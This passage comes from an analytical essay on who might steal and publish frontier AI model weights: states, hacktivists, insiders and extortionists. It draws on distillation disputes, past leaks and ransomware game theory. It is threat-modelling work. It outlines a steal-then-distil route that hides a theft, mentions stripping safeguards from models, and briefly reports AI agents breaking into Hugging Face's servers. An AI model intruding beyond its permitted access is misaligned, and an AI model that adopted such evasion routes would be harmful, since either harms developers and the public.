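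Closed developers' revenue nevertheless kept rising in 2026, partly because their models cost more. If open-weight models handle 60% of tokens and closed models cost 30 times as much per token, closed developers still collect about 95% of the money. At ten times the price, they collect about 87%. Demand for AI was also growing fast enough for a company to lose share and still sell more than before.

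Many of OpenRouter's customers are programmers who shop around for cheap models, so its records probably exaggerate the share of open-weight models in the whole market. But the records also leave out use by companies that run such models on their own machines, and Uren noted that the congressional investigators thought this use could be large.

Free models have put some pressure on closed developers. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years, in August 2025, when closed developers were feeling the competition, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. But Francis, who argued that free models could destroy the American laboratories, conceded that this might never happen. The laboratories were well funded, with valuations approaching $1 trillion, and customers might keep paying more for models they preferred.

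A stolen frontier model published online could do more harm than any of these releases, because it would match the best closed model exactly and arrive without warning. But it would also be harder to use, because companies the size of Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor could hardly build their products on a stolen model, even a free one. All three told the investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and all three use Chinese open-weight models that the developers released for such use.

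### Copying through outputs

According to the American government, Chinese companies have gained much of the benefit of stolen weights by training their own models on the outputs of American ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide where requests come from. The agencies concluded that this distillation shortened development and cut the cost of training. They linked Kimi K3 to data taken from Claude Fable 5, which Francis describes as a reduced version of Mythos for the public.

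Much of the detailed evidence comes from the victims. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports. When Anthropic banned the accounts, others replaced them within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges amounted to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples used to fine-tune R1 came to about 6.4 billion tokens.

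These figures suggest that the companies wanted the data badly, but they don't show how much it improved their models. CNAS acknowledged that nobody outside the companies can measure this, since it would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that pattern, but a focus on the skills that customers pay for would explain it equally well. CNAS mainly argued that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would not keep copying data unless it worked, which is plausible but circumstantial.

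In the American advisory, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but R1 came out in January 2025. The claim cannot be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and given the wrong end date. The broader accusation doesn't depend on this list.

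China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations in a statement of 9 September, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called them baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies use everywhere, and pointed out that American companies had reported distilling Chinese models themselves. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry was right that distillation is common, and developers of free models often permit it, but its statement did not address the fraudulent accounts.

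However much distillation contributed, the companies released the resulting models for anyone to download. For a government that wants to lower American companies' prices, such a release has several advantages over publishing stolen weights. The company that releases the model gets the credit, can sell services around it and can offer customers a licence they can rely on. Other firms can build on it openly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model launched as Japan's largest, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

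A state that stole weights could get the same advantages by training a cheaper model on the stolen one and releasing only the new model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, calls this "take and transfer" and warns that Chinese firms could use it to undercut American ones. It cites no instance of this happening.

| Method | What it requires | What the public gets | Who seems responsible |
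|---|---|---|---|
| Publish stolen weights | A break-in | The original model | An invented group, or nobody |
| Distil through the public service, then release | Many accounts, a capable laboratory, some computing power | An imitation that trails the original | A company, which takes the credit |
| Steal weights, distil in private, then release | A break-in, a capable laboratory, more computing power | Probably a closer imitation | The same company, with the theft hidden |

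The method in the last row should worry a developer more than a public dump would, because the developer might never discover the theft. A thief with the weights can question the model without limit and see the reasoning that companies hide from ordinary users. A model trained on that output would look much like one distilled through the public service. A sudden jump in a competitor's abilities would be suspicious, but it could also come from honest progress.

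Distillation through the public service works only on models that the public can use, and developers now withhold some of their best ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If they withheld more, or detected copying more reliably, a rival would have a stronger reason to steal weights. That would not necessarily lead to more stolen weights being published, because unreleased models have the most exclusive value and a country able to use one would want to keep it to itself. Distillation removes most of China's reason to publish stolen weights, and without it China would probably steal weights and hoard them. Countries without capable AI laboratories can't use distillation to build a competing model, so they keep whatever reason they had to publish stolen weights.

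### Hiding behind an invented group

The best-known case of a state publishing a foreign company's unreleased products is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. On 24 November, intruders calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of the studio's computers. Over the following weeks they published employees' personal data, executives' emails and several films, including *Annie*, which had not yet reached cinemas. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two journalists to kill North Korea's leader. The group's first public messages did not mention that film, and an email to executives a few days before the attack had asked for money.

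On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing malware and internet addresses it had previously linked to North Korean hackers. North Korea denied responsibility. Some private security researchers at first doubted the FBI's conclusion and suspected former employees. In January 2015 President Obama imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer whom they could not arrest.

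Hiding behind an invented group gave North Korea less than four weeks before the American government formally accused it. That delay would matter to a state that feared an immediate response, but it wouldn't hide the state for good. The punishment was light mainly because the United States had few ties with North Korea left to cut. A state that trades heavily with the United States would need a much better disguise and would have to maintain it for years.

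Like a model's weights, a film costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy, and free copies reduce what the owner can charge. But North Korea had no use for *Annie* and lost nothing by publishing it, whereas its hackers could use a frontier model. The case shows that a state will publish stolen products to punish a company, but not whether it would publish one worth keeping.

The Sony hackers also had a grievance that anyone could understand once people connected the attack with *The Interview*. A state that invented a group to publish a model would need to give it a motive too, and opposition to closed AI would be enough. The public would have trouble telling such a group from real activists.

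### What the state would give up

A state that publishes a stolen model shares it with every other country, including the one it stole from. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that if China stole a system able to automate AI research, its greater energy supply and willingness to build could shift the balance of technological power. That advantage would depend on only China and the original developer having the system.

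Publishing a stolen model would also lose the state its access to the developer. A spy inside a laboratory, or an undiscovered hole in its network, can deliver the next model as well as the current one. Suppose that with each new model there is a one-in-four chance that the developer finds and closes the hole. The state would then get four models on average, including the one it already has, so publishing the first would give up three more. The calculation is crude, but it shows why intelligence services dislike exposing a source to harm a rival once. The loss is smaller for a state that could do little with any of the models.

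Retaliation is harder to estimate, because the United States has so far responded mostly to distillation, a lesser offence than breaking in. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. The accusations seem to have caused friction without stopping diplomacy. The September advisory came out shortly before more talks between the two governments, and the Commerce Ministry's angry reply still said that China was willing to hold the dialogue on AI that the two countries' leaders had agreed on.

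The commercial consequences for China had begun to grow by the end of the year. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described a bill that would have the government identify companies that copy American models and consider sanctions against them. In October the United States made public an order barring DeepSeek from its civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The Commerce Department then announced a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Cursor told congressional investigators that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although its owner, SpaceX, sells a competing model and had other reasons to switch.

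Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, raised the theft of model weights in letters in autumn 2026. He wanted the United States to do more than guard closed models, and told Rogin and Frankel in the summer that it also had to lead in open-source AI. If American companies published stronger models, a foreign state would gain less from publishing a stolen one, because customers would already have a lawful free alternative.

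A theft that American investigators traced to Beijing would give Congress a far stronger case for sanctions than a dispute over user accounts. Just Security recommends escalating in stages, from export restrictions to cutting companies off from the American financial system. It warns that China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. That threat gives China some protection. A smaller country without such leverage would have to hide its role or have little left to lose from sanctions.

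Publishing a stolen model would also hurt the state's own AI companies. In a joint report of 20 November, House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) described free Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. The companies were taking heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing power, and had begun to require some large commercial users to negotiate paid terms. A free copy of the best American model would compete directly with their products. Developers in Japan and Singapore might build on it instead of DeepSeek or Qwen, at least where the law allowed, and more of the world's software would then depend on an American model. The committees had reasons to present China's policy as a coordinated plan, and Chinese companies also publish their weights to attract users and talent, but either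 motive gives the companies a reason to oppose publication.

A state that publishes a capable model can't choose who uses it, so its enemies can use it too. The committees reported that in late September and early October 2026 somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The next attacker might target a Chinese or Russian bank. Safeguards offer little protection. The committees estimated that anyone could remove them from one leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

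China has already accepted some of this risk. In September an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company the advisory calls Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Beijing let the company publish it anyway. But according to the committees, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A government uneasy about giving away its own companies' best models would probably be even more uneasy about releasing a stronger foreign one.

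### Which states might do it

China is the obvious example of a well-equipped follower, a country that trails the leader but has strong laboratories and a good number of chips. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months. China gains more from using a stolen model than from publishing it to weaken its rivals' advantage, and distillation already lets Chinese companies release cheap imitations. It might publish the stolen model if the United States were about to pull far ahead and it had no hope of using the model in time. Even then, it could hide the theft by releasing a model trained on the stolen one instead.

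Publishing makes more sense for a state with hackers but few chips and hardly any AI industry. It has no leading AI company of its own to protect and cannot serve a model to millions of customers. But it may have more use for the model than it seems. A hacking team needs only a few servers, which it can rent under a false name. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. To a team that steals on that scale, a secret model that finds weaknesses nobody else can find could be worth more than embarrassing an American company.

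Such a state could also trade the weights to a better-equipped ally for oil, weapons or diplomatic protection. Banerjee's doubts about how much cash a buyer would pay apply less to a trade between governments that already cooperate. The ally would want the weights to stay secret, so the state would not publish them while the two countries needed each other. A state that publishes at once has probably found no ally willing to trade, or has a grievance that matters more to it than what a trade would bring.

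A state in open conflict with the United States has less to fear from exposure. It may already be under heavy sanctions, and the war may cut off its access to the laboratory anyway. The diplomatic damage that Banerjee thought decisive would then be small. Harming an important American company would also be a war aim, especially since the American military uses the industry's products. Francis noted that language models had been part of the targeting process in American operations in Iran.

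Publishing the weights in wartime could cause economic damage and humiliation, and perhaps share a powerful tool with sympathisers abroad. But it would not take the model away from the American military, and an enemy that wanted to find the model's weaknesses would do better to study it in secret. A state with enough computing power to use the model in its own cyberattacks would have to weigh the benefits of publishing it against those of keeping it secret.

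A state in conflict could also threaten to publish. If it had stolen an American company's best model, it could warn that it would put the weights online in response to further sanctions or attacks. To be believed, it would have to prove that it had the weights, for example by sending the developer part of the file, which would alert the developer to the break-in. The threat would lose force as free models improved, so the state would have to use it early.

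## Would hacktivists or insiders publish one?

Hacktivists and insiders who oppose closed AI have the clearest reason of any thieves to publish a stolen model, because they want to give everyone a copy. Hacktivists have published stolen emails, source code and surveillance tools, but nobody is known to have published a stolen frontier model for a cause. Few people with this motive could get hold of the weights, and a leak might damage their cause.

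A thief who objects to one company controlling a powerful model would not achieve their aim by keeping the weights or selling them to a government, because a second small group would then control the model too. Only publication ends the developer's exclusive control. It needs no data centre, buyer or negotiation, so a person with few resources can do it once they have the file.

Some activists threaten to publish stolen data before they release it. In July 2015 a group calling itself Impact Team said it would release the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, unless the owner closed the site. The owner refused, and the group published the records in August. Someone with a stolen model could similarly demand that the developer release it or give up a military contract. An activist would lose less by giving a warning than a spy would, because the spy has continuing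 access to protect.

### The case against closed models

The idea that people should share restricted knowledge even when the law forbids it is much older than today's AI. In *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), the American programmer Aaron Swartz attacked publishers who charge for access to scientific papers. He told students, librarians and scientists with access to the papers, "You have a duty to share it with the world". He praised people without access for "sneaking through holes and climbing over fences", and urged readers to upload journals to file-sharing networks. By the same reasoning, employees, contractors and approved users at a laboratory that builds closed AI would have a duty to share its models, and hackers would deserve praise for breaking in to take them.

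In January 2011 police arrested Swartz for downloading 4.8 million articles from the digital archive JSTOR with a laptop hidden in a cupboard at MIT (Jackson, 2016, *Just about Anything You Want*). Prosecutors saw the manifesto as evidence that he meant to publish the articles. He never published them, and he died in January 2013, before his trial. The editor of Swartz's collected writings has suggested that his authorship of the manifesto is in dispute.

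Supporters of open-weight models also worry about power. Scott Alexander, a blogger who is neutral on open weights, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user. A company that rents out a closed model can change the terms or refuse a request. If AI becomes central to the economy, he wrote, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

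A third complaint is that companies built closed models from other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal. An activist could argue that such a model belongs partly to everyone whose writing went into it. But this is a better argument for paying the writers than for giving the model away, since free copies pay them nothing. The complaint can even be a reason not to publish a model, since someone who thinks that AI pictures cheat artists may want fewer people to have an image generator.

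Swartz's argument also fits journal articles better than models. Scientists usually want people to read their articles, and readers can do little harm with most of what they contain. A frontier model can do work for its user, including finding ways into other people's computers. An activist who wants to publish one has to believe that wide access does more good than harm, or that a few companies would do more harm with it than the public would.

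Many companies made a version of that argument in an open letter on 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had two dozen signatories on the first day (AI News, 2026) and 235, including OpenAI, by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories wrote that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They argued that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because intruders can break in and outsiders may not notice when something goes wrong. They also conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

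However, the signatories were defending a developer's right to publish its own model. They described distillation as a common and useful technique, but said that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raised legitimate concerns and called for targeted legal and commercial remedies. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed and could be victims of a dump, both signed. Fireworks AI, the hosting company that hackers broke into that October, also signed. Several signatories, such as Nvidia and the companies that host models, earn money when people run open-weight models, and that income depends on customers being able to use the models legally.

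No prominent advocate of open weights seems to have defended unauthorised release. The closest thing to a public argument for it is Swartz's, which predates ChatGPT by 14 years. Shawn Presser helped LLaMA spread in 2023, but only after someone else had leaked it. Someone who published a stolen frontier model might win admirers on anonymous message boards, but the companies that campaign for open weights would probably condemn the theft.

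### Earlier leaks in the name of a cause

The Italian company Hacking Team sold governments software for secretly taking over phones and computers. Its customers included Sudan and Ethiopia, and researchers had found signs that governments were using the software against journalists. On 5 July 2015, someone using the name Phineas Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, contracts and source code. In a guide to the attack published in April 2016, Phineas Fisher wrote that the work had taken about 100 hours and presented it as proof that one person could undo years of a rich company's efforts.

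The files included working attacks on software flaws that the makers did not yet know about. One flaw was in Adobe Flash, which was then installed on a great many computers. By 7 July criminals had added the attack on Flash to exploit kits, which infect people's computers when they visit a website. Adobe released a fix on 8 July. The security firm FireEye reported that two Chinese espionage groups had also started exploiting the flaw through emails to their targets.

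Phineas Fisher objected to governments using hacking tools against dissidents, but publishing the tools gave criminals and other governments' spies a Flash exploit within two days. Adobe could at least fix Flash for everyone who installed its update, but no developer could fix a leaked model that way.

Hacking Team suffered but survived for several years. Italy withdrew the company's general licence to export outside the European Union in 2016, and in 2019 a new owner merged it into a company called Memento Labs. Italian investigators never publicly identified Phineas Fisher. The stated motive is fairly believable, because Phineas Fisher had attacked Gamma, a competitor, a year before attacking Hacking Team and is not known to have demanded money from either company. But Hacking Team's chief executive suspected a government, or somebody with a lot of money.

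On 6 October 2021 an anonymous 4chan user posted a torrent of about 125 gigabytes taken from Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, including source code and records of three years of payments to streamers. The poster claimed to want to "foster more disruption and competition" in online video, called Twitch's community toxic, and boasted of giving away what Jeff Bezos had paid $970 million for. Twitch blamed a server configuration mistake and reset streamers' broadcast keys. The poster had labelled the torrent "part one", but no second part is known to have followed, and nobody has publicly identified the person.

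The Twitch leak does not seem to have produced the competition the leaker wanted. A rival streaming service needs an audience, which source code doesn't supply. Publishing a model's weights would do more to increase competition, because any company with enough chips could offer the same model if it were willing to take the legal risk.

In July 2024 a group calling itself NullBulge published about 1.1 terabytes of internal messages and files from Disney's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. On its website, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the group claimed to protect artists' rights and wrote, "We believe AI-generated artwork harms the creative industry and should be discouraged." According to ITPro's *What's really motivating the Disney hackers?*, the group said a Disney insider had given it access. The group also published that person's medical records and saved passwords.

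NullBulge turned out to be Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old from Santa Clarita, California. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025) describes what he admitted. Early in 2024 he posted a program on GitHub and other sites that claimed to make AI art but secretly gave him control of the user's computer. A Disney employee, the supposed insider, downloaded it that spring. Kramer found the employee's stored passwords, logged into Slack and copied the files in May. In July he contacted the employee by email and on Discord, posing as a member of a Russian hacktivist group, and threatened to publish everything. The employee didn't reply, so Kramer published the files on 12 July.

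Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what Kramer wanted in return for his silence. One of the two crimes he admitted was threatening to damage a protected computer, which under American law requires an intent to extort money or something else of value. But the fake AI art program would also have attracted people whom an opponent of AI art might want to punish. FindLaw concluded that he was "a single person with unclear motives". In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to a year and three months in prison, MyNewsLA reported. By then Disney had decided to stop using Slack in most of its business (Lake, 2024, *Disney says most of its business will stop using Slack*).

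An announced cause is weak evidence of who published something and why. As an invented example, suppose that one in four people who publish stolen files are sincere activists, and that 90% of them announce a cause. Suppose that 45% of the others, including extortionists, pranksters and state hackers, also announce one as cover. Among 80 leaks, 18 sincere activists and 27 others would announce a cause, so only 40% of the announcements would be sincere. The announcement raises the probability that a publisher is sincere from 25% to 40%, which is still less than half.

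The thief's actions before publishing are better evidence of motive. Kramer threatened his victim privately before speaking publicly, while Phineas Fisher had already attacked a similar company. Investigators of a published model would want to know whether anyone had tried to sell it or asked the developer for money.

### Could an outsider get in?

RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for a study of how to protect model weights, and ranked attackers by how much they can spend on a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused the ranking to study how to protect research secrets.

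| Rank | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
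| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The RAND researchers then described five levels of security, each of which should resist attackers of the same rank. Level 2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere, and should stop most lone professionals. Level 3 should stop major criminal groups and insiders. The researchers wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and some of the experts they interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder an attacker of the highest rank.

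Judging by the time they reported or the methods they used, Phineas Fisher and Kramer belong around rank 2. Both succeeded against companies that were not guarding a frontier model, and a laboratory with level 2 security throughout should stop most people like them. But the developer has to stop every one of them. If 50 such hackers each had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one got in. In practice the chances are not independent, because all 50 would face the same defences. A laboratory that had closed every common route would stop nearly all of them, but a single open route might let in several.

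Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed some routes even amateurs can use to reach a laboratory's research secrets, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick. These attacks rely on defenders' mistakes. But an attacker who reaches an employee's laptop is still far from copying the weights, which a careful laboratory keeps on a few monitored servers.

The size of the file gives the defender another chance to detect a theft. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, and argued that this made copying easier to notice. But Kramer took 1.1 terabytes from Disney through one employee's Slack account, so an organisation can miss a transfer of that size when it isn't looking for one. A laboratory has much more reason to watch its weights than Disney had to watch its chat archive.

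AI tools could make a small group more capable than its rank suggests. Rank 2 describes one person working for about a month, while rank 3 describes ten people working for three to five months, or 30 to 50 months of labour in total. To match rank 3, a lone hacktivist would need AI to multiply their work roughly 30 to 50 times, and would still lack the servers and stolen accounts that an established criminal group already has.

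Evidence from 2026 suggests some increase. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer, and the intruders at the South Korean banks had their DeepSeek-powered tool. Small groups can also download models that others have already stripped of safeguards, usually called "abliterated" models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under that term on Hugging Face.

However, neither attack shows that a hacktivist could take weights from a frontier laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the world's richest AI companies, and nothing published about the bank attacks suggests that the attackers were amateurs. A frontier laboratory can also use its newest model to search its own systems for weaknesses months before anyone can download an equally good one. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate its break-in because the safeguards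 on closed models mistook the work for an attack. A laboratory investigating a break-in can switch off the safeguards on its own models.

Banerjee called an ideological release very unlikely. He added that he wouldn't worry much about weak attackers even if AI enabled them to steal a model, because states would then be even more dangerous. That is reasonable if the concern is who could do the most with a stolen model. It is less relevant to publication, since a state with ample computing power would probably keep the weights to itself and a hacktivist wouldn't.

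### People who already have access

An insider can skip much of the work in the table. RAND placed insiders in rank 3, although they have far less money and skill than a criminal group, because someone like a senior researcher may already have access to sensitive systems. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Level 2 security is not designed to stop them, and the researchers called them one of the biggest risks for a system protected only to that level. The experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

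Most employees of a frontier lab have strong reasons not to publish its model. Many own shares that a leak could make less valuable. The list of suspects would be short, and access logs would shorten it further. People who choose to work at a company that sells closed models are also less likely than most hackers to think closed models are wrong.

An insider's reason for turning against an employer may also be a reason not to publish its model. An employee who thinks the company is building something too dangerous would increase the danger by publishing the model. Someone who wants to expose the company's conduct can do more with internal documents, which show what managers knew and decided. The insider most likely to publish weights is one who thinks the company is too powerful and doesn't think the model is very dangerous.

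Insiders also include the staff of outside organisations that run a developer's model on their own machines with its permission, since they may be able to copy it. An employee of a Mistral customer leaked Miqu, and someone approved for access probably leaked LLaMA. Such people don't own shares in the developer, and may know little about how much a leak would harm it. The risk of a leak grows with every customer, contractor or government department that holds its own copy.

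A state could also exploit an insider's ideals by having its agents pose as open-source activists and promise to publish any weights the insider gave them. An employee who would refuse to sell a model to a foreign government might agree to give it to the public, and the state could then keep the weights to itself. Intelligence services have long recruited people by pretending to represent someone else, although no case involving model weights is publicly known.

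### What would the cause gain?

Someone who wants a strong model that no company controls can already download one. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are only about six months ahead of open ones, so a thief who published one would risk prison for something that would mostly give the public similar capabilities a few months early.

The gain from publishing would be larger for a model its developer had judged too dangerous for general release, such as Mythos Preview, so the most valuable model to publish would also be the most dangerous.

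Publishing one stolen model would not end a company's control of AI either. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, people who download an open-weight model today can use it but can't become a frontier laboratory, because training a better model takes enormous computing power. The developer would release its next model under tighter security, and the public would again have to wait or rely on another theft. Swartz hoped that enough people would join in to end restricted access. That might have worked for journal articles, which any student with a library account could copy, but very few people have access to the weights of a frontier model.

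A dump could also lead governments to restrict lawful open-weight models. The United States was already considering limits on Chinese ones in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had indicated he opposed a ban, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued against one in his first post on X. Willison read the open letter as an attempt to prevent such restrictions. Anthropic did not sign it, and Astral Codex Ten quoted the company as supporting open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

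Alexander expected that criminals would eventually use an open-weight model to do serious damage, and that the government would then panic and ban such models. He argued that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after them. If he is right, publishing a stolen frontier model could bring the ban forward, because it would give criminals stronger hacking tools than any open-weight model available at the time. Legislators might not distinguish carefully between a model a thief published and one a company released.

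An activist could reply that a leak would prove the open letter's point that people can break into closed models too. Some legislators might agree. But after a dangerous model had spread across the internet, a government would be more likely to demand better security at the laboratories and stricter rules for websites that host models. Those rules would affect Hugging Face and the companies that release models legally, which supporters of open AI depend on for the next model. A hacktivist who cared most about long-term access to open models would therefore have good reason not to publish the stolen one. A hacktivist who mainly wanted to hurt a company would not have that reason.

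## How does an unpaid ransom turn into a leak?

Some thieves would publish a stolen model because somebody refused to pay them. Data extortion is now a routine criminal business, and groups run leak sites where they name organisations that have not paid and post their files. The security firm Check Point counted 2,830 victims on these sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

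No AI developer has publicly reported a ransom demand for the weights of a frontier model. The closest known case is an attempt in May 2026 to sell source code from Mistral AI, with a threat to release it for free if nobody bought it.

### Theft, proof, price and deadline

Traditional ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and sell the key that unlocks them. Many gangs now copy the files first, so they can also threaten to publish them. Others have stopped encrypting and rely on the stolen copy alone.

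The victim then has to believe that the theft happened. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examines 452 attacks reported to the Dutch police or to a company that helps victims. In about half of them, the researchers could not tell, even afterwards, whether the criminals had taken any data. The paper models the problem as a signalling game, in which the criminal knows whether the theft succeeded and decides whether to claim it, while the victim sees only the claim and decides whether to pay. With parameters close to those of real attacks, criminals in the model tended to claim a theft whether or not they had committed one.

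Showing a victim what was stolen can help or hurt the criminal. In two of the Dutch cases, the criminals sent a list of the stolen files. One victim saw that the list included customers' data and paid, although it had backups. The other decided from the list that the files did not matter and refused to pay, and the criminals published them.

A thief with a model's weights can offer much better proof, because the developer still has the original to check against. The developer can pick 20 random places in the file and ask for the numbers stored there. A thief who had only half the file would have about a one-in-a-million chance of holding all 20. If the thief gets them all right, the developer knows that the thief has the model, but not how many copies exist or who else has one.

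Thieves setting a ransom often don't know what the victim's files are worth. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, by Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, models this problem together with the victim's uncertainty about the theft. In this kind of model, attackers who can't judge the value ask for less and earn less, according to a summary in *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025). Asking for too much can also fail. Among publicly known cases, the median demand that victims rejected was $700,000, while the median in settled cases was $250,000, according to DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026). Someone who had stolen a frontier model could read in the press what such models cost and earn, and would probably ask for a great deal.

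The extortionist sets a deadline, usually a few days away. A short deadline forces executives to decide before their investigators know what is missing. A thief with a stolen model has another reason to hurry, because the model loses value as open-weight models catch up. If the deadline passes without payment, the thief can extend it, look for a buyer, publish the files or give up.

### Why publish when nobody pays?

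Publishing brings the extortionist no money from the victim who refused, and it takes some work and adds some risk. Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, modelled the choice. They assumed an attacker who cares only about money, a victim who can't bargain and a very small chance of punishment. The full model includes locked files, but a developer whose model has been copied still has its own files, so that part drops out:

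*attacker's profit = p × R + s × A*

*victim's payoff = −p × R − s × L*

*R* is the ransom, *L* is the victim's loss if the attacker sells the data, and *A* is the attacker's profit from a sale, or zero if a sale would lose money. *p* is 1 if the victim pays, *s* is 1 if the attacker sells, and each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose the attacker and the victim care only about money and meet only once. The attacker moves last and sells the model whenever a sale is profitable, whether or not the victim has paid. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay. If there is no buyer, the attacker still doesn't publish the model, because a free release would earn nothing.

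Criminals who attack many victims have a reason to publish data when a victim refuses to pay, because doing so makes later victims take the threat more seriously. Li and Liao concluded that a group that threatens to publish data, but doesn't sell it, does best by always publishing when a victim refuses and never publishing when a victim pays.

In an invented example, a gang's typical victim would lose $2 million from a leak. Victims think the gang is 30% likely to publish if they refuse to pay and 20% likely to publish even if they pay. Paying therefore cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth $200,000. If the gang publishes the data of everyone who refuses until victims think refusal carries an 80% chance of a leak, and the chance after paying stays at 20%, paying becomes worth $1.2 million. A later victim who pays half of what paying is worth then brings in $600,000 instead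 of $100,000. If each publication costs the gang $20,000 in work and risk, the extra $500,000 covers 25 of them.

This reasoning has a weakness, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978 as the chain store paradox. A gang has no reason to publish its last victim's data, because there are no later victims to influence. If everyone knows this, publishing the second-last victim's data won't influence the last victim, and the same logic applies to every earlier victim. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a reputation is still worth building if many encounters remain and the other side has even a slight suspicion that the threatening side would enjoy carrying out its threat. Real gangs also rarely know which victim will be their last, as the paradox assumes they do.

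An established gang that stole a frontier model would therefore have a strong reason to publish it after a refusal, because its hundreds of other victims would all hear what it did. OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the most prominent targets, and police officers told Meurs and colleagues that criminals sometimes choose whose data to publish, favouring large organisations to build a reputation for hitting such targets.

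A lone thief who stole one model and planned to retire would have no future victims to impress, but could still benefit from seeming reckless, because people pay more to someone who might publish out of spite. Paying such a thief is also risky. GuidePoint Security, a firm that responds to ransom attacks, concluded that small, opportunistic groups without an established name are much more likely to deceive their victims and demand money again.

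### How much is silence worth?

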